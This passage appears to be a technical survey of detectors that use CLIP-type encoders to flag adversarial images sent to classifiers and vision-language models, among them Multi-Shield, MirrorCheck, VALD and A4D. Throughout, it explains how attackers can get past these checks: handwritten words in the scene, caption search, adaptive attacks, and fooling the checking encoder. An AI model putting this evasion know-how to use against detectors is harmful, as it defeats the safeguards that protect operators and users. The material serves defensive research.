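Even with a good AUC in that test, a low score isn't strong evidence of an attack. Zhang, Balagopalan and colleagues took the original datasets, without planted errors, and examined by hand the 200 pairs in each that plain similarity ranked as most suspicious. The caption was wrong in 19.5% of these pairs on COCO, 32.5% on Flickr30k and 5.5% on CIFAR-10. The rest were correct despite their low scores. Someone looking for attacks would count all 200 pairs from each dataset as false alarms, although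 finding wrong captions is still useful.

The researchers warn that such errors may cause rare subjects, under-represented languages and images of minority groups to be flagged more often. They recommend having an expert review flagged pairs rather than deleting them automatically. The same advice suits an attack detector, particularly when a rejection affects the person who uploaded the image.

LEMoN itself adds information from similar pairs to the plain similarity. For an image x with caption y, the suspicion score is

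s = d(x, y) + β·sₙ + γ·sₘ

where d is one minus the cosine similarity. To compute sₙ, the method finds the clean collection's images most like x (30 of them in the standard setting) and measures how far their captions are from y. For sₘ, it finds the captions most like y and measures how far their images are from x. Close neighbours count more than distant ones, as do neighbours whose own image and caption match well, and β and γ set the weight of the two terms.

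With its weights tuned on labelled examples, this method raised the AUC from 0.938 to 0.956 on COCO and from 0.641 to 0.704 on the X-rays, but lowered it slightly on Flickr30k, from 0.948 to 0.945. A few hundred labelled examples were enough for the tuning. The gain might carry over to attacked images if the attacker worked on a model other than the checking encoder. If the attack has moved the image's embedding in the checking encoder, the method will look up the wrong neighbours, and a false caption that fits the moved embedding may fit those neighbours too.

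A filter trained to check captions can do better still, but only on data like its training data. CapFilt, which was trained on correct COCO captions, reached an AUC of 0.993 on COCO but 0.497 on the X-rays, which is no better than chance.

### Negation, counting and word order

A precise, correct caption can still mislead the check because CLIP handles some ordinary features of language badly. Negation is the best-documented case. Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues found in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025) that CLIP-type models give "a dog" and "no dog" nearly the same embedding.

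Researchers tested how well models such as CLIP handle negation by having them choose among four descriptions of each image, which differed in what they affirmed or denied. On VOC2007, a set of everyday photographs, CLIP chose correctly 82% of the time when the right description named objects in the picture. When the right description instead said that something was absent, CLIP chose it only 3% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The models often chose a false sentence such as "This image does not include a dog" for a picture of a dog, apparently because the sentence names the dog and they ignore the "not".

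This can cause the check to miss false captions and flag true ones. A false caption such as "a street with no cars" may match a picture of a street full of cars very well. A true caption such as "a beach with no people" may score lower because it mentions people the picture doesn't contain. Similarly, when the researchers added true statements about absent objects to COCO captions in retrieval tests, CLIP's recall (the share of searches with the right image among the top five) fell by 6.8%.

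Larger encoders don't solve the problem. Alhamoud and colleagues found no improvement with size across CLIP models with 86 million, 307 million and 632 million parameters. They also found that the newer SigLIP and AIMV2 did no better than the CLIP baseline. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the same collapse in large CLIP and SigLIP models.

The training data largely explain why image-text models tend to ignore negation. According to *Not Just What's There* (2026), at most 0.7% of the captions used for pretraining contain negation. *Know "No" Better* (2025) adds that the captions that do contain it often don't match their images. A model therefore rarely sees "no" used correctly, and ignoring the word does little to worsen its performance in training.

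Retraining on artificial negated captions helps somewhat, but unreliably. ConCLIP, a version of CLIP trained for negation, still lost 18% in a retrieval test with generated pictures that differed in a single object. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* reports that some models retrained this way began associating queries with unrelated images.

For a caption check, editing the text is probably easier. An operator can delete the negated phrase and compare the picture with "a beach" alone. This hardly works for radiology, where reports often consist of findings that are absent. Alhamoud and colleagues found that BiomedCLIP's accuracy on chest X-rays fell by 15.8% when the descriptions contained negation. This may partly explain why the same encoder had such trouble telling right reports from wrong ones.

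Word order and counting cause similar errors. CLIP is poor at distinguishing "a dog chases a cat" from "a cat chases a dog", which uses the same words. *Omni-NegCLIP* (2026) mentions several methods that try to improve CLIP's handling of object order, relations and attributes. Radford and colleagues listed counting objects among CLIP's weaknesses when they introduced the model. A caption check has a fair chance of catching an attack that turns a dog into a lorry. It would probably miss one that only makes the target model report five people instead of three, because both numbers fit the picture about equally well in CLIP's embedding space.

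### Writing inside the image

A person can often make a picture match a false caption without using gradients, by writing the false word on a piece of paper and placing it in the scene.

For *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) collected 1,162 photographs of objects, each with an unrelated word handwritten on a sticky note beside the object. They compared each photograph's embedding with the embeddings of the correct label and the handwritten word, and counted how often each text had the higher cosine similarity. They also made a clean version of each photograph by covering the writing with the note's colour, so any difference in similarity between the two versions comes from the word and not the paper.

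Across 99 encoder models, the handwriting cut accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points. The accuracy of OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14, the type of encoder used in LLaVA-1.5, fell from 99.1% to 40.1%, so it matched the picture with the handwritten word more often than with the object. Words added digitally in a standard typeface cut accuracy further, by an average of 36 points, and larger notes reduced it more than small ones.

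In one of the paper's examples, a photograph of a clock with the word "taxi" beside it received a probability of 87.6% for "taxi" and 12.4% for "clock". At CLIP's usual temperature of 1/100, this means the cosine for "taxi" was only about 0.02 higher than for "clock". The test records which label scores higher, so it doesn't directly show how far the false label's similarity rises. But if the correct label still scores near the normal level for a match, a false label that outscores it will probably also pass a caption check.

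CLIP responds to writing because its image encoder carries the meaning of visible words into the final embedding. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) summarises research that traced this to particular attention heads (components that move information between parts of the image) in the encoder's later layers. These heads pass the words' meaning to the class token, the vector from which the model makes the image embedding. The embedding of a clock with "taxi" written on it therefore partly reflects the meaning of "taxi", and matches a caption about a taxi better than it would without the word.

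Training data strongly influence the effect. Westerhoff and colleagues compared ViT-B/16 models that differed only in their training pictures and captions. Accuracy on the photographs with handwriting was 69.2% for a model trained on LAION-2B, a large web collection, and 88.7% for one trained on CommonPool, an unfiltered collection. Accuracy dropped to 71.2% when the training data included only the CommonPool pairs that scored well with OpenAI's CLIP. The researchers think this filtering passes on CLIP's own weakness. This is plausible, because a picture that contains the words of its caption would score well and survive the filter.

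SigLIP also resisted better than the original CLIP, with 81.4% for its ViT-B/16 version. Model size made no noticeable difference. A caption check should at least avoid the original OpenAI encoders if the images may contain writing.

Harmless text in an image, such as a shop sign, a T-shirt slogan or a subtitle, also pulls the embedding towards its words and away from the rest of the scene, so a correct caption that doesn't mention the text may score too low. Screenshots and memes need either a threshold set on their own clean sample or no caption check.

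### Who wrote the caption

On a marketplace or a social network, the person who uploads an image usually writes its caption too. An attacker who controls both can pass the check by altering the image until it matches the caption. The earlier results on ImageBind showed that this is easy when the attacker has access to the encoder.

An attacker can also leave the image unchanged and search for a caption that passes the check. Suppose unrelated captions score 0.15 on average with a given image, with a standard deviation of 0.03. At the threshold of 0.2307 from the worked example, about 0.36% of them would pass. An attacker who tries 1,000 such captions would have a 97% chance of finding at least one that passes, if the scores are normal and independent. Captions that serve a particular purpose will resemble each other, so the search would take longer, but it requires only a copy of a publicly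 available encoder and a list of phrases.

Candidate captions can pass the check without making sense to a person. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (2025) points out that CLIP's training isn't ideal throughout the embedding space, so an image and a text with similar embeddings don't always have similar meanings. In its experiments with words written into pictures, false words misled the model more often when their embeddings were closer to the picture's, and the paper suggests choosing attack words by this similarity. Ranking captions by the same measure would help an attacker choose one.

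The check is more reliable when the text comes from a separate source, such as a manufacturer's product description or a museum catalogue written before the image was submitted. Even then, an attacker who knows the text can prepare an image to match it. Keeping the caption secret until after the upload would make this harder, but someone impersonating a known product could guess roughly what its description contains.

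An attacked image with an accurate caption can also pass the check if the attack targets a separate classifier and barely changes the image's CLIP embedding. For example, an altered photograph of a dog captioned "a dog on a lawn" passes even if the classifier classifies it as a lorry, because the caption check doesn't use the classifier's output.

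## Checking an image against the attacked model's own answer

A detector can compare an image with the attacked model's own answer, either a class label or a sentence, so it needs no supplied text. A separate encoder measures how well the answer fits the image. For example, if an attack makes a classifier label a picture of a dog "lorry" but does not fool the encoder, the encoder still places the picture near "dog", and the mismatch with "lorry" reveals the attack. The check does not detect attacks that fail to change the answer.

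### Multi-Shield

The simplest version for image classifiers is Multi-Shield, from Villani and colleagues. It works in five steps:

1. The classifier assigns the image x to a class j.
2. For every class i in the dataset, the system writes a prompt Pᵢ of the form "Picture of a parrot".
3. CLIP embeds the image and all the prompts, and the system computes the cosine similarity h(x, Pᵢ) for each class.
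4. The system computes a rejection score, R(x) = maxᵢ h(x, Pᵢ) − h(x, Pⱼ), which is the gap between the best similarity of any class and the similarity of the predicted class.
5. If R(x) is zero, the system returns the classifier's answer. If R(x) is positive, it abstains.

The score is zero exactly when the classifier's class is also the one CLIP ranks highest, so Multi-Shield in effect returns a class only when both models predict the same one. The table gives an example with a picture of a dog, three possible classes and invented similarities.

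| Situation | Dog | Cat | Car | Classifier's answer | R | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean picture | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.17 | dog | 0 | dog |
| Attack on the classifier only | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.17 | cat | 0.26 − 0.23 = 0.03 | abstains |
| Attack on the classifier and CLIP | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.17 | cat | 0 | cat |
| Clean picture that CLIP gets wrong | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.16 | dog | 0.25 − 0.24 = 0.01 | abstains |

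In the second row, the perturbation has hardly changed CLIP's scores, and the system rejects the image. In the third, the attacker has lowered the dog score by 0.04 and raised the cat score by 0.03, which is enough to make the system accept the wrong answer. An attacker with access to CLIP's gradients can easily make changes of that size within the usual perturbation budget of 8/255. In the last row, the system wrongly rejects a clean image.

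Because R compares two texts for the same image, anything that shifts all the similarities equally cancels out. If a photograph is so dark that its similarity to every class drops by 0.04, R stays the same. A check against a single caption doesn't cancel these shifts, so it needs a separate threshold for each source of images.

The drawback is that the operator can't choose the false-positive rate, which depends on how often CLIP disagrees with a correct classifier. A variant would abstain only when R exceeds a small threshold. At 0.02, for example, the hard clean picture in the table would pass and the image in the second row would still fail. But attacks that turn one class into a very similar one would go undetected more often.

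### What Multi-Shield achieved

Villani and colleagues tested the system with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks that need no tuning, at a budget of 8/255. They report robust accuracy, which counts an attacked image as a success if the system classifies it correctly or abstains. A system that rejected every image would score 100%, so the figures mean little without the accuracy on clean images, where abstaining counts as an error.

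For an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, robust accuracy rose from 0% to 91.8%, and clean accuracy fell from 94.8% to 92.7%. The other 8.2% of attacked images got through because CLIP's first choice happened to be the same wrong class as the classifier's. In the adaptive attack, the attacker knew both models and all the prompts, and searched for an image that both models would put in the same wrong class. This attack reduced robust accuracy to 20.4%.

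The table shows this classifier with a selection of the others, all in percent. "Alone" means the classifier without Multi-Shield.

| Classifier | Clean, alone | Clean, protected | Attacked, alone | Attacked, protected | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 94.8 | 92.7 | 0.0 | 91.8 | 20.4 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against attacks | 88.7 | 87.0 | 66.8 | 93.3 | 69.6 |
| ImageNet, trained against attacks (ViT) | 70.9 | 63.8 | 10.3 | 88.7 | 17.4 |
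| ImageNet, trained against attacks (Swin) | 75.1 | 67.1 | 27.0 | 89.4 | 32.5 |
| Food-101, ResNet-50 | 80.3 | 77.3 | 0.0 | 97.7 | 74.4 |
| Food-101, ViT-B/16 | 86.2 | 83.4 | 0.0 | 98.6 | 27.9 |
| STL-10, ResNet-50 | 97.9 | 97.2 | 0.3 | 98.8 | 61.2 |
| STL-10, ViT-B/16 | 97.8 | 97.0 | 0.0 | 99.2 | 17.2 |

The check works well on every dataset against an attacker who ignores CLIP. It also lowers accuracy on clean images, slightly for CIFAR-10 and much more for ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes leave far more room for CLIP's answer to differ from the classifier's. All four ImageNet classifiers lost between 7 and 8 points of clean accuracy because the system rejected images they had classified correctly. The system also rejects some clean images that the classifier got wrong, but Villani and colleagues don't report how many. The total share of clean images rejected for the Swin classifier could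 therefore be anywhere from 8% to 33%.

Under the adaptive attack, the system almost stopped abstaining. With the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, it rejected only 0.4% of the images. The other 20 points of its robust accuracy came from images that it still classified correctly, which means that the attack had not found a wrong class that both models would predict. For the remaining 79.6%, the system returned a wrong answer with no warning. When Villani and colleagues attacked either of their CLIP models directly, its accuracy fell to 0%, so any remaining protection comes from the need to push both models to the same wrong class within one perturbation budget.

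How much remains seems to depend on how much the two models differ. On all four of the smaller datasets where Villani and colleagues compared architectures, the adaptive attack did the most damage to the classifier based on a vision transformer. The CLIP encoders in their CIFAR-10 and ImageNet tests were also vision transformers. If the same was true on the smaller datasets, a single perturbation probably worked better on two transformers than on a transformer and a ResNet.

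Results against ordinary attacks can be misleading. Under such attacks on the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, Deep Neural Rejection, an older detector that inspects the classifier's internal features, had higher robust accuracy than Multi-Shield, 96.1% against 91.9%. When the attacker adapted, Deep Neural Rejection fell to 0% and Multi-Shield to 20.2%. On one classifier trained against attacks, the two were practically equal under adaptive attack, at 66.6% and 66.9%.

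For CIFAR-10, the researchers used an existing CLIP image encoder already fine-tuned on that dataset, so the small loss of clean accuracy there may not carry over to an encoder without that fine-tuning. The method also needs meaningful class names. Villani and colleagues note that labels such as "Class 1" and "Class 2" give CLIP nothing to match, and a factory that sorts parts by serial number would first have to write a description of each part.

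### Comparing all the class probabilities

Multi-Shield ignores how confident either model is. Mumcu and Yilmaz (2024), in *Fast and Lightweight Vision-Language Model for Adversarial Traffic Sign Detection*, use that information in ViLAS, a detector for road signs. Their system turns the similarities between the image and all the class names into probabilities q with a softmax, and compares these with the classifier's probabilities p:

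α = ½ [ D(p‖q) + D(q‖p) ], where D(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another and is zero when they are identical. Suppose the checking encoder gives a dog picture the probabilities 0.95 for dog, 0.03 for cat and 0.02 for car. If the classifier gives 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, α is about 0.015. If an attack changes the classifier's probabilities to 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01, α is about 3.8. The detector flags the image when α exceeds a threshold. Unlike in Multi-Shield, the operator controls the false-positive rate, by setting this threshold at a chosen percentile of the scores for clean images.

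Mumcu and Yilmaz trained a small encoder pair (ResNet-50 for images, DistilBERT for text) instead of using an existing CLIP model. They trained it on GTSRB, a set of traffic sign photos in 43 classes. They then attacked four sign classifiers with four types of attack, including a patch attack, which pastes pictures of other signs onto the sign, and a light attack, which imitates daylight or street lamps shining on it. They counted only attacks that changed the classifier's answer.

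| Classifier attacked | PGD | FGSM | Patch | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| ViT | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.98 |

The average AUC is 0.94, compared with 0.75 for a method that removes noise from the image and checks whether the classifier's output changes. Patches were the hardest attack to detect on average, perhaps because a picture of another sign makes the image resemble that sign to both the checking encoder and the classifier.

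Replacing the custom encoders with ordinary CLIP ViT-B/32 cut the average AUC to 0.43, which is worse than guessing. Mumcu and Yilmaz conclude that the task needs an encoder trained on relevant images, but an AUC below 0.5 needs a more specific explanation. If CLIP spreads its probabilities thinly over 43 similar signs, α mostly measures the classifier's confidence, which is usually highest on clean images. Clean images would then look more suspicious than attacked ones. The results fit this explanation, since the only three AUCs above 0.5 came from PGD, which tends to produce very confident errors.

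A second detector by the same researchers supports that reading. In *Multimodal Attack Detection for Action Recognition Models*, Mumcu and Yilmaz apply the same score to video classifiers that recognise actions. They run frozen CLIP on 32 evenly spaced frames, average each action's similarity over the frames, and compare the resulting probabilities with the classifier's. With the classifier's raw probabilities, the average AUC over four attacks and four classifiers was 0.736. The average rose to 0.911, with no case below 0.837, when they replaced the raw probabilities with 1 for the predicted action and 0 for the rest.

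The change helped most against an attack that makes the video's colours flicker. Under that attack, the classifiers had very low confidence, giving the wrong action an average probability of only 0.06 to 0.39, compared with 0.92 to 0.99 under PGD. For one classifier, the AUC against flickering rose from 0.265 to 0.870. The traffic-sign test of CLIP used raw probabilities, so CLIP may be able to do better on that task than the test showed. Trying both versions would be worthwhile when building such a detector.

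Both systems are fast. Mumcu and Yilmaz measured 4.4 milliseconds per sign on an RTX 4090 graphics card and 18.5 on an ordinary processor, with 0.36 GB of storage. CLIP took 9.3 milliseconds on the graphics card and 333.6 on the processor, and needed 1.6 GB. The video detector handled 290 frames per second on the RTX 4090 and 78 on a GTX 1080 Ti, while a typical stream runs at 30. Neither study tested an attack aimed at both the attacked model and the detector. Mumcu and Yilmaz say an attack that also fooled the vision-language model could succeed.

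### Turning a caption back into an image

A model that writes sentences has no fixed list of classes, so the checking encoder has nothing to rank the answer against. The obvious substitute is the cosine similarity between the image and the sentence, with a threshold, exactly as for a supplied caption. Fares, Ziu and colleagues (2024), in *MirrorCheck*, take a longer route:

1. The target model describes the image x in a text t.
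2. A text-to-image generator, usually Stable Diffusion, draws a new picture from t.
3. One or more image encoders embed the original and the new picture, and the detector averages their cosine similarities.
4. The detector flags x if the average is below a threshold.

If an attack makes the model describe a dog as a red fire hydrant, the generator draws a hydrant, which doesn't match the original picture of the dog. Fares and colleagues avoid comparing the image with the sentence directly because vision-language models handle positions and verbs badly and treat a sentence much like a bag of words. Generating a picture may not remove this weakness entirely, because Stable Diffusion 1.4, their main generator, encodes its prompt with a CLIP text encoder. A distinction that CLIP doesn't capture can therefore also be missing from the new picture.

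Similarities between input and generated images lie on a different scale from those between images and texts. For BLIP, a captioning model, a ResNet-50 version of CLIP gave an average similarity of 0.70 for clean images and 0.40 for images under a targeted attack called AttackVLM. Scores for individual images varied widely, with a lowest clean score of 0.16 and a highest attacked score of 0.82. A caption such as "a man on a beach" leaves out most of the details, so the generated image sometimes looks very different from the original.

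In tests with 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked images each, MirrorCheck classified 66% to 98% of images correctly, and a randomised version classified 67% to 99% correctly. One of the two was the best or joint-best detector in 10 of 12 combinations of model and attack. Results were strong for UniDiffuser, BLIP and BLIP-2 but weak for MiniGPT-4, where the better version reached 67% and three competing detectors reached 85%. When the attacked model was a classifier, the generator drew the label the classifier gave. On DenseNet, the randomised version with a single encoder detected FGSM attacks with 85% accuracy and PGD attacks with 84.5%. Accuracy against PGD on MobileNet was 77.5%.

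Fares and colleagues also used CLIP to compare the image directly with the answer, but the accuracy was surprisingly low at 51% to 62%, hardly better than guessing. When Zhang, Balagopalan and colleagues tested the same comparison on swapped COCO captions, the AUC was 0.938, which would correspond to an accuracy of about 86% if the scores were normally distributed with equal spread. A successful targeted attack also produces a caption for another image, so an encoder unaffected by the attack should do about as well. Perhaps the attack had affected the baseline's CLIP model, or the threshold was poor. The direct comparison is worth trying with an unrelated encoder before adding image generation.

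The full pipeline takes about 15 seconds per image on an RTX A6000: 0.2 seconds to write the caption, 5 to generate the new picture and 10 to compute the similarities. Cutting the generator from 50 steps to 10 reduces the total to 1.2 seconds, reportedly with a small loss of accuracy. That is still about 200 times as long as the 6 milliseconds Vashagh and Razavi-Far measured for a check that encodes the image once.

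The method for setting the threshold also has drawbacks. Fares and colleagues choose the value with the largest difference between the true-positive and false-positive rates, which requires attacked examples and can produce many false alarms. In the BLIP test with the ResNet-50 encoder, the detector caught 90.5% of attacks and flagged 9.6% of clean images. At those rates, a service that received 10,000 images, ten of them attacks, would catch about nine attacks and get about 960 false alarms.

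### MirrorCheck's own adaptive tests

The randomised version of the detector is harder to attack. For each image, it picks one of several generators and a random subset of encoders, and adds new random noise to the encoders' weights, so an attacker can't know in advance which combination will check the image.

To test this, Fares and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of the target model, the generators and the ten encoders. Gradients can't pass through written words, so the researchers trained a small network to translate the target model's internal caption features directly into the generator's input, and used it to approximate gradients through the whole chain. They averaged these gradients over the random choices and took 100 PGD steps within 8/255 to search for an image that would produce the attacker's chosen caption and still resemble the picture generated from it.

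Detection accuracy was close to 95% with three encoders at the two lower noise levels, and above 98% with seven or more at every level. At the highest noise level, it rose from 71% with one encoder to 99% with ten.

These figures come from ten pairs of images and targets. Even if the detector had caught all ten attacks, the true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 70%, and repeating the test with new random seeds doesn't enlarge the sample of images. The translating network also supplies only approximate gradients, so an attack may have failed because the approximation was poor. There is still reason to expect some robustness, because the attacker has to make the model describe something that isn't in the picture and also make the picture resemble that description for many encoders at once.

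### When the checking encoder is the one under attack

All these detectors depend on the checking encoder still matching the image with the right content. If the attack has shifted the image's embedding in that encoder toward the wrong answer, the image and the answer will match, and the detector will miss the attack.

The clearest case is a target model that is itself a zero-shot CLIP classifier, which predicts the class with the highest cosine similarity to the image. If Multi-Shield checked the prediction with the same CLIP model and the same prompts, its best class would always match the predicted class, so R would be zero and the system would never reject an image, attacked or clean.

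The argument is looser for a captioning model, because a language model generates the answer from the encoder's output, but the effect is the same. The captioner writes its sentence from the shifted embedding e(x′). If the captioner is good, the sentence's text embedding is close to e(x′), and a check with the same encoder measures that closeness.

When Mumcu and Yilmaz used ResNet-50 both as the sign classifier and as the checking image encoder, their AUC against PGD was 0.13, meaning that the attacked image looked *less* suspicious than the clean one in 87% of random pairs. PGD makes the classifier very confident in a wrong answer, and the perturbation evidently pushed the checking encoder toward the same answer. The AUCs against FGSM, patch and light attacks were still 0.81, 0.84 and 0.92, probably because these cruder attacks fit the attacked network less closely and transfer less completely.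 When the classifier was ResNet-152, a larger relative of ResNet-50, the AUC against PGD was 0.80, compared with 0.98 or 0.99 for the three unrelated classifiers.

The MirrorCheck experiments show the same problem with pictures in place of text. Fares and colleagues checked UniDiffuser under the targeted AttackVLM attack with five different CLIP image encoders:

| Checking encoder | Average similarity, clean | Average similarity, attacked | Accuracy |
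|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.720 | 0.414 | 91.6% |
| ResNet-101 | 0.818 | 0.628 | 91.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.758 | 0.515 | 90.2% |
| ViT-L/14 | 0.723 | 0.516 | 87.4% |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.750 | 0.807 | 36.6% |

With ViT-B/32, the attacked images matched the pictures generated from their false captions better than clean images matched theirs, probably because the attack targeted this encoder. Turning the caption into an image gave no protection, because the false embedding of x′ is close to real pictures of the false content as well as to sentences about it. Averaging all five encoders restored accuracy to 87.0%, slightly below most of the unaffected encoders individually.

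The table also suggests that a small difference between encoders can be enough. ViT-B/16 still caught most of these attacks, though it differs from ViT-B/32 only in the size of the image pieces it processes. This is only partly reassuring, since Zhang, Jha and colleagues found that perturbations often transfer between related encoders.

LLaVA-1.5 contains CLIP ViT-L/14, so the checking encoder should be a different model, preferably one with a different architecture and training data. An operator who uses a commercial model often doesn't know which encoder it contains, so several unrelated checking encoders are safer than one. A flag from any of them is more informative than their average score, which a single fooled encoder can raise. Using the most suspicious score causes more false alarms, so it needs its own threshold. An attacker who knows the checking encoders can still optimize the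 image against all of them.

### Comparing the model's answers with one another

A detector can avoid relying on a separate image encoder by asking the target model several times and comparing the answers as text. Kadvil, Fares and Tal (2026), in *VALD*, do this in the second stage of a longer procedure. (The video detector described above happens to have nearly the same name, VLAD.)

The first stage is a filter that needs little compute. It makes ten slightly altered copies of the image by cropping, masking pixels, blurring and JPEG compression, and runs them through the target model's own vision encoder. If the average cosine similarity between the copies' embeddings and the original's is above a threshold, the image counts as clean and the model answers as usual. The threshold lets about 95% of clean images through. The filter can use the attacked encoder without being circular because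 it measures how stable the embedding is, not whether it fits an answer.

For each remaining image, the target model describes the original and all ten copies. A small sentence encoder turns the eleven descriptions into embeddings, and the detector computes the cosine similarity Sᵢⱼ of every pair. It divides each row of the resulting table by the row's sum, so that row i becomes a set of shares Qᵢ showing which descriptions resemble description i. It then computes the divergence D(Qᵢ‖Qⱼ) for all pairs and flags the image if any value exceeds a threshold.

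An invented example shows why this picks out the odd answer. Two descriptions of a snowy bench have a similarity of 0.8 to each other and 0.1 to a third description, of a beauty product. The bench rows are (0.53, 0.42, 0.05) and (0.42, 0.53, 0.05), and the divergence between them is about 0.02. The beauty product's row is (0.08, 0.08, 0.83), and the divergence between the first bench row and this one is about 1.5.

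If the image fails both stages, a larger language model, Gemma-3-27B, reads all eleven descriptions and writes a new one from the details that most of them share. VALD therefore returns an answer even when it detects an attack, whereas Multi-Shield abstains.

Kadvil and colleagues tested the system on 1,000 COCO images with LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-v2 and Qwen3-VL-4B. It flagged 91.2% to 99.9% of attacked images, depending on the attack and model, and passed 93% to 96% of clean ones. Most of the attacks it missed had hardly changed the caption. The recovered answers were good. They used a sentence encoder to measure the similarity between LLaVA's caption and the true one, which under an attack called MF-ii was 0.268 without the defence and 0.716 with it. On clean images, the similarity was 0.722 without the defence and 0.723 with it.

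Comparing the answers adds little to the detection. The first stage clears nearly all the clean images that the system passes, and the second stage, which compares the answers, clears only another 0.5% to 1%. The descriptions from the second stage are needed mainly for the repair, and they are slow to produce. An image that passes the first-stage filter takes 1.9 seconds, compared with 1.8 seconds without any defence, but one that goes through every stage takes 22.9 seconds.

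False alarms matter less in this system than in one that rejects images, because the user still gets a usable caption. Each false alarm takes about 20 seconds of computing. When 95% of the test images were clean, only about 57% of the flagged images were attacks. If one image in 1,000 were an attack and the error rates stayed the same, that share would drop to about 2%.

The method depends on alterations that disturb the attack more than the image. An attacker can prepare for these alterations, as M-Attack does by including cropping in its own optimisation. With cropping as the only alteration, VALD's caption score under M-Attack was 0.359, no better than the 0.360 without a defence. Blurring alone raised it to 0.707, and the mixture of alterations reached 0.673. With thresholds set on COCO, VALD also wrongly flagged more of the clean images from another collection, Flickr8k.

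Agreement between the answers doesn't guarantee that they are right, either. Kadvil and colleagues describe a noisy picture of two motorcycles. The model reported three motorcycles for most of the altered copies, and the combined caption also said three.

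## Checking an image against a fixed set of text prompts

A detector can compare every image with the same prewritten prompts, so it needs neither a caption nor the target model's answer. It then checks whether the image's scores are similar to those that clean images usually produce.

The prompts can describe damage to the image, such as "An image with noise", or ordinary content, such as animals and vehicles. Researchers have tested damage prompts on attacks against separate classifiers and content prompts on attacks against CLIP itself.

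### Ten prompts about damage

A4D, which Krakover and colleagues presented at the computer vision conference ECCV 2026, uses ten prompts:

- "An image with noise"
- "An image with unnatural texture"
- "An image with digital distortions"
- "An image with corrupted pixels"
- "An image with adversarial perturbations"
- "An image that was modified artificially"
- "An image with strange visual artifacts"
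- "An image with high-frequency noise"
- "An image that contains tampering"
- "An image with pixel-level manipulation"

The operator prepares the detector with clean images only:

1. Collect 200 clean images of the kind the detector will check, and embed them and the ten prompts with CLIP.
2. Compute the cosine similarity of every image with every prompt, which gives a table of 200 rows and ten columns.
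3. Standardise each column by subtracting its mean m and dividing by its standard deviation σ.
4. Find the first principal component of the table. This is the set of ten weights v (with squares adding up to one) whose weighted sum varies most among the clean images.

The suspicion score of a new image x is then

s(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ (cos(x, tⱼ) − mⱼ) / σⱼ

where tⱼ is prompt number j. Take an invented case with three prompts. Clean images have average similarities of 0.200, 0.190 and 0.210 with them, and standard deviations of 0.010, 0.012 and 0.008. A new image scores 0.215, 0.205 and 0.218, so it lies 1.5, 1.25 and 1.0 standard deviations above the averages. With equal weights of 0.577, its score is about 2.17. If the similarities have a correlation of 0.3 with each other and the scores are normal, 5% of clean images score above 2.08. The detector would flag this image at that setting, although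 no similarity has risen by more than 0.015.

The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so software may return weights that give attacked images low scores instead of high ones. An operator with no attacked images to test can choose the sign that makes most weights positive, since all ten prompts describe damage.

The score is simpler than the procedure suggests. If u is the image's embedding and all embeddings have length one, each cosine is a dot product, and the formula reduces to

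s(x) = u · w − c, with w = Σⱼ (vⱼ / σⱼ) tⱼ

where c is a constant. A4D therefore compares each image with one artificial text vector, which the operator computes in advance. Nearly all the running time goes into the image encoder, and Krakover and colleagues measured 9.1 milliseconds per image on an RTX 3090 in batches of 64.

### What A4D detects and what it misses

The table gives A4D's AUC for four classifiers. FGSM, PGD, BIM (an earlier form of PGD without the random start), AutoAttack and Square were limited to changes of at most 8/255. Carlini-Wagner (CW) and DeepFool have no such limit and search for a change with a small Euclidean length.

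| Classifier attacked | FGSM | PGD | BIM | AutoAttack | Square | CW | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.994 | 0.998 | 0.936 | 0.780 | 0.776 |
| ResNet34 | 0.947 | 0.980 | 0.963 | 0.968 | 0.956 | 0.863 | 0.856 |
| DeiT-Small | 0.992 | 0.982 | 0.978 | 0.984 | 0.978 | 0.773 | 0.786 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.938 | 0.954 | 0.832 | 0.979 | 0.982 | 0.628 | 0.635 |

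Except in the last two columns, these results are strong for a detector that has no access to the classifier. If the scores were normally distributed with equal spread, the detector would catch about 93% of FGSM attacks on Wide-ResNet (AUC 0.996) at a 1% false-positive rate. It would catch only 11% of CW attacks (AUC 0.780) at that rate, or 29% at a 5% false-positive rate.

Krakover and colleagues attribute the weak results to the shape of the perturbations. They extracted the edges of 200 images and of the perturbations added to them, and found that CW and DeepFool perturbations follow the image's edges more closely than the others do. The other perturbations look more like random noise, which CLIP is sensitive to.

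The size of the perturbations could explain the results equally well. CW and DeepFool search for small changes, while FGSM moves every pixel value by the full 8/255. A noise estimator that measures fine detail with wavelets, without a neural network, had an AUC of only 0.50 to 0.51 against CW and DeepFool, so these two attacks evidently add very little noise. Scaling CW perturbations up to the length of FGSM's and rerunning A4D would help separate the two explanations.

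Comparing A4D with the wavelet estimator, which doesn't use CLIP, helps show how much CLIP contributes. The two had the same AUC, 0.996, against FGSM on Wide-ResNet. The wavelet estimator did better against FGSM and AutoAttack on ResNet34 (0.996 and 0.976) and slightly better against FGSM on ConvNeXt-Tiny. Someone who only needs to detect FGSM could therefore leave out CLIP. A4D was ahead in the other 24 of the 28 combinations, often by a wide margin, as with BIM on Wide-ResNet (0.994 against 0.829) and Square (0.936 against 0.703).

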